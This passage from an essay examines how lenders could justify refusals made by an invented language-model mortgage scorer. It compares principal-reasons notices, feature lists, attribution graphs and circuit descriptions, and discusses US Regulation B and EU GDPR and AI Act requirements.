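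*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* then considers public reason, a more promising basis for authority. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, quote Reuben Binns's definition, which requires rules and decisions to rest on common principles rather than controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. A lender might meet this requirement by publishing the considerations it uses and its reasons for using them. A graph could then help people check whether the model follows the published policy.

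Huang and Grote use "justification" mainly for the last item on the list, the decision to use a model at all. The epistemic part of this justification is that the model has to be reliable. The moral part includes whether the model is fair and whether the institution uses its power legitimately. Experts establish reliability from the model's record on cases outside its training data, so transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass. Applicants cannot be expected to check this themselves, and the burden of proof is on the developers and the lender.

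A circuit can still help, because a model that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate. The occupation classifier was perfect on its one-sided training data, and its circuit showed why it would fail on other data. Huang and Grote also warn that what a model predicts can diverge from what people care about, as when a health system predicts patients' costs to estimate their needs. The invented mortgage model is an extreme case. Its developers trained it to predict text and follow instructions, not to predict repayment, so the lender would first have to show that its scores are related to repayment at all.

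Huang and Grote cite an opposing view from Dishaw, who holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision rather than justifying the model as a whole. The mortgage case suggests that a lender has to do both. Even if the model is generally reliable and fair, an applicant refused because of a false entry in their file has a complaint that other refused applicants do not.

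### The account as a premise

The best reply to the two-lender argument accepts its conclusion but denies that it matters much, because no fact justifies a decision on its own. A scan showing a blocked artery justifies surgery only if surgery is appropriate for such blockages. Similarly, the account of the model could supply a factual premise, and a public standard could supply the rest of the justification.

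*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just. It cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that someone who gives a reason for a decision typically provides a rule or principle broader than the decision. For example, a lender who writes "because you paid late twice" implies that late payments may count against anyone.

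For the place names at the bank, the argument is short:

1. The location of a home may play no part in a lending decision.
2. The home's location lowered this applicant's margin by 0.1, through "rural place names".
3. Therefore the bank broke the rule.

The second premise comes from the account of the model, and the bank could not easily have learned it from the file. For the late payments, suppose that a published standard covers cases like the applicant's:

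1. A lender may refuse anyone who has paid late twice in the past year and wants to borrow more than 90% of a home's value.
2. This applicant paid late twice in the past year and wants to borrow 92%.
3. Therefore the lender may refuse.

This argument does not depend on the model. The second premise comes from the file, and the conclusion would follow even if the lender had decided by tossing a coin. The model becomes relevant only if the standard also restricts the reasons for a decision, for example by allowing refusals because of late payments but not because of location. The lender must then also show that it refused because of the late payments and not for any forbidden reason. So interpretability contributes a great deal to justifying a refusal when the rule restricts what may influence it, but little when the rule only covers who may be refused.

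Even under a rule about influences, a partial account of a decision can prove that the lender broke the rule but cannot prove that the lender followed it. Finding one forbidden influence is enough to show a violation. To justify the decision, the lender has to rule out every forbidden influence, including any that no feature captures.

A milder rule prohibits a refusal only if it depends on a forbidden factor. Applying this rule takes more than a list of the factors that influenced the decision. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who was turned down for a job but would have got it with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that Kenji can contest the decision because changing his race alone would have reversed it, even if the extra year is the smaller change and race was not the main reason for the rejection.

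Two forbidden factors can also determine a decision together when neither does alone. If each contributed −0.5 to a margin of −0.8, removing either would leave a refusal at −0.3, but removing both would produce an approval at +0.2. An investigator who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the lender's refusal did not depend on forbidden factors.

### When the account does not fit the standard

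The syllogisms work because "late payments" and "rural place names" correspond to terms that a rule might contain. Many features will not correspond to any such term. For example, no lending rule mentions "unreliable borrower" or a feature that is active on slightly old-fashioned phrases in the notes.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates both with job performance and with membership of a legally protected group. They propose presuming that taste stands in for group membership unless the employer can show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that taste might instead reflect some unknown trait that matters at work. Researchers who inspect models for errors tend to presume the opposite and keep any pattern that is not obviously wrong. In lending, the US Federal Reserve Board has taken the stricter approach, recommending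 that each factor have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. The choice of presumption could decide the case of an applicant refused over old-fashioned phrasing.

Another difficulty is that nobody chose the model's weights. Somebody set or approved every number on a scorecard and can say why, whereas the mortgage model's −0.9 came out of training. Taylor considers whether an automated system could have reasons "by proxy", those of the company that uses it, but notes that companies usually keep these hidden too. Even a lender that disclosed everything might have reasons only for using the model, not for this particular weight.

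The lender could adopt the weight afterwards by checking it against repayment records and taking responsibility for it. But the weight of −0.9 applies to only one file. In the invented graph, late payments affect the margin only through "unreliable borrower", so they have no effect when other information keeps that feature at zero. The lender would have to approve a whole pattern of weights, which would require something closer to a circuit description than to a single graph.

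Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. They argue that when people can't tell by intuition whether a rule is reasonable, evidence that it was developed with care and thought can sometimes justify it. A lender could point to this record when asked about a strange weight in its model, though a careful process can still produce a weight that is indefensible.

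The error term causes the most trouble, once the lender no longer has the perfect account imagined at the start. Of the −0.8, −0.3 again has no label. The lender might set this aside, along with the place names, and add up the rest:

$$0.4-0.9-0.6+0.7=-0.4$$

The result is still a refusal, so the lender could argue that the permitted considerations were enough on their own. That argument would be good if the error term were a single influence, but it could be the sum of two, such as +0.5 from a good record with another bank and −0.8 from the applicant's race. If the contributions simply add, removing only the forbidden ones (−0.8 for race and −0.1 for location) raises the margin to +0.1, and the model approves.

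A small error term can therefore still contain a forbidden influence that isn't small. The lender can get better evidence without looking inside the model, by changing the name on the file and running the model again.

### Judging decisions by their results

Some philosophers would say the lender needs none of this. Buijsman (2026) describes their position in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* before arguing against it. Alex John London points out that medicine often uses treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable can leave diseases undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan adds that people can find discrimination in the pattern of outcomes without explaining the model.

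Buijsman connects these arguments to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and each verdict is justified because it comes from that procedure, even if it is mistaken. A lender with this view would defend the refusal by pointing to its record of good decisions.

However, that record covers defaults only among approved borrowers. The lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its evidence is weakest for refusals, which are the decisions applicants want it to justify.

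Taylor also favours judging outcomes, for a different reason. Asking for someone's reasons treats them as a rational being, and she thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. She compares her proposal with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which looks at what women face rather than what misogynists think. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to demand a political response, whatever is going on inside it. Taylor accepts that nobody has yet shown how well information about outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

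Bias against village applicants is hard to detect from approval rates when there are few of them. Suppose that a lender approves 27% of all applications, as Gemma did in the mortgage experiment, and receives 20 from villages. If villagers resemble other applicants, it should approve five or six of them. Approving only three could be a sign of bias, but three or fewer approvals would occur by chance about one time in six. An investigator could detect the influence of location with far fewer files by changing the address in each one, or by measuring the effect of the model's "rural place names" feature.

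Buijsman's own objection is that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of decisions when people make the final choice. In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and then saw the answers of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, no better than the 55.5% for people without the system, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

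These results count against relying on accuracy alone, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and he proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision rather than of the model. For instance, the mortgage model could flag files for attention, and an official could then refuse an applicant because of late payments and a large loan, under the lender's published policy. The official could defend that refusal without an attribution graph, provided that the flag was not the real reason for it.

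### The right outcome from the wrong feature

A second applicant to the bank has also paid late twice and wants to borrow 92% of a home's value. The bank's policy requires it to refuse such loans, but the model uses neither fact and rejects the application only because the home is in a village. The applicant has not lost a loan that the bank should have granted, but they may still have been wronged.

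*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes doing the right thing from "getting things right". Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, but someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. By this test, the bank's model made the right decision but did not get things right. However, the test assesses an agent's response to a situation, and it is unclear whether a model responds to anything in that sense.

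In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant avoid this problem by placing the duty on the decision-maker. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties are epistemic, meaning they concern how the decision-maker forms beliefs about a person, and others are practical. The topics they discuss under the epistemic duties include inaccuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence.

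The bank seems to have failed on two of these counts, since it ignored the late payments and used the applicant's address. On this view, the applicant has a complaint against the bank whether or not the model has reasons. The complaint is about how the bank treated them rather than the loss of the loan, so the natural remedy is a new decision, which would probably be another refusal.

Such a complaint matters even though the outcome was correct, because the same feature will affect other people. A model that refuses this applicant for living in a village may also refuse a neighbour who has always paid on time, and it may approve someone in town with the same late payments. A sceptic could still call the complaint too slight. *No right to an explanation* argues that cases in which only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision are too rare to support a general right to explanations.

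Whether the bank wronged this particular applicant depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule exists to stop lenders from abandoning villages, the breach did no harm to an applicant the bank had to refuse anyway. If it exists because nobody should have their address held against them, the breach wronged the applicant even though the outcome was correct.

### Holding models and officials to the same standard

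Bank officials also refuse people for bad reasons, and nobody asks to see how their brains reached the decision. Taylor warns that a right to explanation would demand far more openness from institutions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries. *No right to an explanation* likewise objects that its opponents require more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. Huang and Grote link this concern about a double standard to a 2019 article by Zerilli and colleagues.

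Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. There are at least two plausible grounds for a higher standard in lending. A bad weight in a widely used model can affect applicants everywhere, whereas an official's bad mood affects only the applicants whose files that official handles. People also know roughly which improper motives to look for in an official, but a model might approve everyone for a reason few would think to check, such as A being a more common letter than B.

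Asking for reasons can, however, improve a person's decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that officials who must explain themselves tend to slow down, take more care and worry about what a reviewer will think. A graph drawn after the model has answered cannot improve that answer, though the lender may use it to fix or replace the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for end users do little for three of the purposes that reasons serve in law: better decisions, due process and respect for human agency. Such explanations do serve another purpose well, strengthening the decision-maker's authority, but this worries the researchers because a convincing explanation can also manipulate people. A tidy letter based on an attribution graph might persuade an applicant to accept a refusal that they should have challenged.

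Much of the dispute about double standards disappears if the standard concerns the grounds for a decision rather than the mechanism behind it. The rule against using location applies to both the bank's officials and its model, but the evidence of a breach differs. For an official, it might be a letter, a pattern of past decisions and answers to questions. For the model, the bank can rerun the same file with a different address, then look for place-name features if the result is unclear. Nobody can run that test on an official, so a bank that required only the same evidence from its model as from its officials would give up the better evidence.

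## What the applicant could do with each account

A refused applicant usually wants an account of the decision in order to act on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency responsible for Regulation B, which implements the country's main law against credit discrimination. In a circular it has since withdrawn, the agency said that the notice lenders send after a refusal is meant to help identify discrimination, show people how to improve their credit, and let them correct a lender's mistakes. An applicant may also want to argue that a factor counted for too much.

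### The notice that lenders already send

Regulation B (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*) gives a lender that refuses a completed application 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or explain how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows lenders to leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning that the applicant moved in too recently.

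For scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reporting the largest shortfalls. Suppose late payments contribute −0.5 to the average applicant's margin, and the loan-to-value ratio contributes −0.1. The invented applicant's contributions were −0.9 and −0.6, so the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.5. The notice would list the loan-to-value ratio first, although the late payments lowered the score more. Both orders are correct, but only the order in the notice depends on how the applicant compares with other people.

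Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan doubt that lenders use the suggested methods. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), they group these notices with counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned $5,000 more". Both give a few factors and leave out the rest. A feature list, a graph and a circuit description can contain more, but that does not make them better for every purpose.

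| Aim | Notice of principal reasons | Feature list | Attribution graph | Circuit description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a factual error | Points to an entry to check | Can expose a misreading of a correct entry | Can show where a correction had no effect | Can show that other files have the same problem |
| Detect a forbidden factor | Only if it was a principal reason | Includes small influences that have a label | May lose small influences in pruning | Good for a common pattern, poor for one person |
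| Dispute a weight | Gives no weight | Gives a weight for this file | Adds the route by which the factor counted | Helps compare similar files |
| Change the outcome next time | Suggests what to work on, often without a direction | Poor | Poor | Poor, except as a general guide |

### A correction that the model ignored

Some errors are easy to find without any account of the model. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its outdated records show debts too high for her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. Showing Aisha her file would be simpler and would reveal any wrong entry.

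Suppose instead that the file is right but the model misreads it. The note in the invented file records two late payments, but also records that the customer had paid on time and the bank had made a mistake. The model still refuses with a margin of −0.8. The "late payments" feature has an activation of 3.0 and contributes −0.9.

A notice giving "late payments" as the reason would be accurate, since they did lower the score. But the applicant would receive the same notice if the correction had never reached the file, if the model had overlooked it, or if an official had read it and not believed it. The applicant would naturally send proof of the bank's mistake, and the lender could truthfully reply that it already had this information.

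The feature list narrows the possibilities, because it shows late payments lowering the score even though the file contains the correction. The late-payment feature's activation alone would prove little, because a later feature might cancel its effect. An investigator can check by running the file through the model with three versions of the note.

| Note in the file | "Late payments" activation | Margin |
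|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| Two late payments, the bank's mistake | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| No note | 0 | +0.2 |

The correction made no difference to the margin, and the model approves the file without the note. The applicant could now write:

> You refused me mainly because of late payments. Your own file records that these were the bank's mistake and that I had paid on time. Your software took 0.9 off my score anyway, as if I had paid late, and it approves the same file without the note. Please decide my application again without counting these payments against me.

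Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The letter should easily be enough to trigger a review, but it may not be enough to overturn the refusal, because an official could still conclude that a loan for 92% of the home's value is too risky.

The three runs would have exposed the problem without any features. If the file held only one short note, the investigator would probably have thought to try them. In a 40-page file, the feature list would help the investigator choose which sentences to vary. A graph could also show that "late payments" still raised "unreliable borrower" by 1.8 and that nothing in the correction lowered it.

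Testing more files would show whether the applicant was unlucky or the model often makes this mistake. If the model ignored such corrections in 150 of 200 files, deciding one application again would not be enough, and the lender would have to repair the model or stop using it for these cases.

### Forbidden factors and disputed weights

A notice of principal reasons can omit a forbidden factor that had only a small effect. "Rural place names" lowered the invented applicant's margin by 0.1, so the notice would probably omit it. The feature list includes it unless the lender cuts the list short.

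Counterfactual explanations usually recommend whatever is easiest to change, so they are unlikely to mention race, which nobody can change. Barocas and colleagues warn that such an explanation could conceal a decision that depended largely on race, and could leave people believing that the result had been under their control.

A lender can also choose which true explanations to give. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for giving people only the explanations that suit the decision-maker. They propose letting applicants choose their own changes and see what the model would have decided. An applicant who suspects that race or location affected the decision could then, in effect, request a paired test. The lender has to limit the number of requests, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

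That limit can be a serious obstacle when factors matter only in combination. For example, a model might accept a White man but reject a White woman and a Black man with the same record. With five suspect factors, there are 31 combinations to try.

An applicant can't dispute a weight without knowing roughly what it was. An ordinary notice doesn't have to say whether a factor counted for or against them. The feature list gives late payments a weight of −0.9. The applicant could argue that this is too large a penalty for anyone, but the repayment records needed to settle that question belong to the lender.

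The applicant could also argue that a generally sound pattern does not fit them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often causes fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. Similarly, an applicant with plenty of money in the bank might have paid late while in hospital.

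To make this argument, the mortgage applicant needs to know only that late payments counted and were decisive, not their exact weight. It is harder to know why a factor normally matters, and none of the four accounts includes that. Yaojun has to connect diet, iron, fatigue and his own illness, and the mortgage applicant has to know that late payments are a warning sign mainly when they result from a shortage of money.

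### Advice for the next application

The feature-based letter told the applicant that the score would have been just high enough without the late-payments signal. This is poor advice, because applicants can change only the facts about themselves or the way the file describes them, and one such change may alter many features. If an action changes the activation of feature $i$ by $\Delta f_i$, the margin changes by approximately

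$$\Delta m\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\Delta f_i$$

The feature list gives the gradients, but not how much a new job or a larger deposit would change the activations. To find that out, someone has to edit the applicant's file and run the model on it again.

Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job to save for a larger deposit. The larger deposit lowers the activation of "high loan-to-value" by 1.0, which raises the margin by 0.4. But the change of employer lowers the activation of "steady job" by 2.5, which reduces the margin by 0.5. The new margin is −0.9, so the applicant is further from approval despite having dealt with one of the two main problems in the letter.

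Barocas and colleagues describe the same difficulty in simpler models that use income and length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment. Waiting for a raise at the current job increases both, so the applicant may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. An applicant who isn't told that length of employment counts could easily make the wrong choice.

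"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" identifies other assumptions behind both methods. To decide which change is smallest, a lender needs a common scale for different factors, and it usually takes the scale from its own data. One lender might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another with $10,000. The two could give the same person different advice, and neither scale reflects which change is easiest for that person. The advice also ignores the rest of people's lives. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job should probably not stay in the old one to improve a credit application.

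The explanations also assume that the model stays the same, but lenders retrain their models. They assume that a change in the right direction always helps, but a model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have spent five or more. Finally, they assume that approval and refusal are the only outcomes, but an applicant who wants a low interest rate may follow the advice and get a loan with a high one.

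Barocas and colleagues point out that people can often change a factor in ways the lender did not have in mind, which is a further problem when the model reads text. An applicant who learned about "rural place names" might leave out the village and give only a postcode. Rewording a note about late payments might raise the margin with less effort than a year of punctual payments, without making the loan any safer.

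The lender could give better advice by running the model on edited versions of the applicant's file, one for each action the applicant is considering, such as borrowing 85% of the home's value or waiting a year. Each version should include the action's side effects, such as lower savings after a larger deposit. The lender can do this without examining the model's features. The advice could still go out of date, so Sandra Wachter and colleagues, cited by Barocas and colleagues, propose treating it as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan even if it has since changed its model.

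### What the law requires

The US rules on credit discrimination changed in 2026, but the duty to give reasons seems to have survived. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the underlying law does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Such liability covers practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The agency's summary mentions no change to the notices that give applicants reasons.

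The changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office. In October, two organisations sued over the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Unless they win, an applicant can no longer use Regulation B to challenge a model merely because it refuses one group more often without good reason. Evidence that the model responded to a protected trait itself may therefore become more important.

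In May 2025, the CFPB also withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular on the subject from May 2026, but the two circulars' numbers are so close that Liput may have confused them. In any case, the regulation and its commentary contain no exception for models that are hard to explain.

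A lender that used the invented model might struggle to comply. The commentary requires the lender to include every factor that was a principal reason, and the error term could contain one that has not been identified. "Unreliable borrower" would not be a good reason to give in the notice either, because it is the model's own intermediate step and the applicant could not check it against the file.

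European law requires more explanation of how a decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

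The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The judges ruled out giving people a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

An attribution graph sent to the applicant as is would probably fail this test because it describes nearly every step. A notice reading only "late payments" would probably fail too, since people must be able to understand how the system used their data. The letter based on the feature list is better, but removing a feature is not the same as changing a person's data. If a new run confirmed that the model would have approved a loan of 80%, the lender could follow the press release's suggestion more directly by telling the applicant so.

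Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the provision behind Mahale's study of rival explanations, extends to decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Most systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027, so the GDPR is the firmer basis for a request made now.

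### Who would read and translate the account

Trained researchers at Anthropic needed one to two hours to understand an attribution graph in outline. At that rate, a lender that refused 1,000 people a month would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours a month to read one graph per refusal, or about 6 to 12 full-time specialists.

Applicants would start with much less knowledge. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently, so most adults should understand "we would have approved a smaller loan". They also cite Grote and Paulo's argument that ordinary people cannot be expected to have the statistical and specialist knowledge needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. Neither point establishes how well people would interpret a list of features.

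An experiment could test this with the bank's mistake. Researchers would give some participants the ordinary notice, some the feature list and some the graph, and count how many noticed that the model had not used the correction. They would also need to include files without a mistake, because an account that led people to report errors that weren't there would waste their time and the lender's.

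Huang and Grote suggest that applicants may need a case worker, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. They compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life well but can't tell which details are relevant. A good doctor knows what to ask, and so could a case worker who had seen similar refusals. The case worker could ask whether any late payment had been the bank's fault, then request the run that would test it.

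The case worker should not depend on the lender. Barocas and colleagues observe that people willingly give lawyers private information and let them make important decisions, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests. Lenders have no such duty to applicants and may prefer an explanation that leads to a more profitable loan.

A language model could do some of the translation far more cheaply. The machine-written descriptions in Arora and colleagues' study were about as good as those written by people, at least for short questions. A model might turn the invented feature list into this:

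> We refused your application because of your late payments and the size of your loan. Your steady job counted in your favour, but not enough to outweigh them.

This paragraph is clearer than the table of contributions and agrees with its largest entries. But it leaves out the 0.3 that nobody can explain, the influence of the address, and the correction that the model did not use. Because it is confidently worded, an applicant could not tell that anything was missing.

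The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case received an explanation showing that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information she received was false.

An expert appointed by that court proposed a way to check such an explanation. The company would disclose the formula, the woman's data and the value it had assigned her for each factor. It would also provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation she had been given was accurate. Other people's scores are personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to submit such material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how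 much the person may see.

A similar check could work for a summary of a language model's decision. Someone who has read only the summary would predict how the model will decide on 20 edited versions of the file, and a checker would then run the model on them. A reader of the summary above would expect the bank's correction to help, but the run would show that it did not. The checker should work for the applicant or a regulator and choose the edits independently, because a lender could pick 20 versions for which its summary leads to correct predictions.
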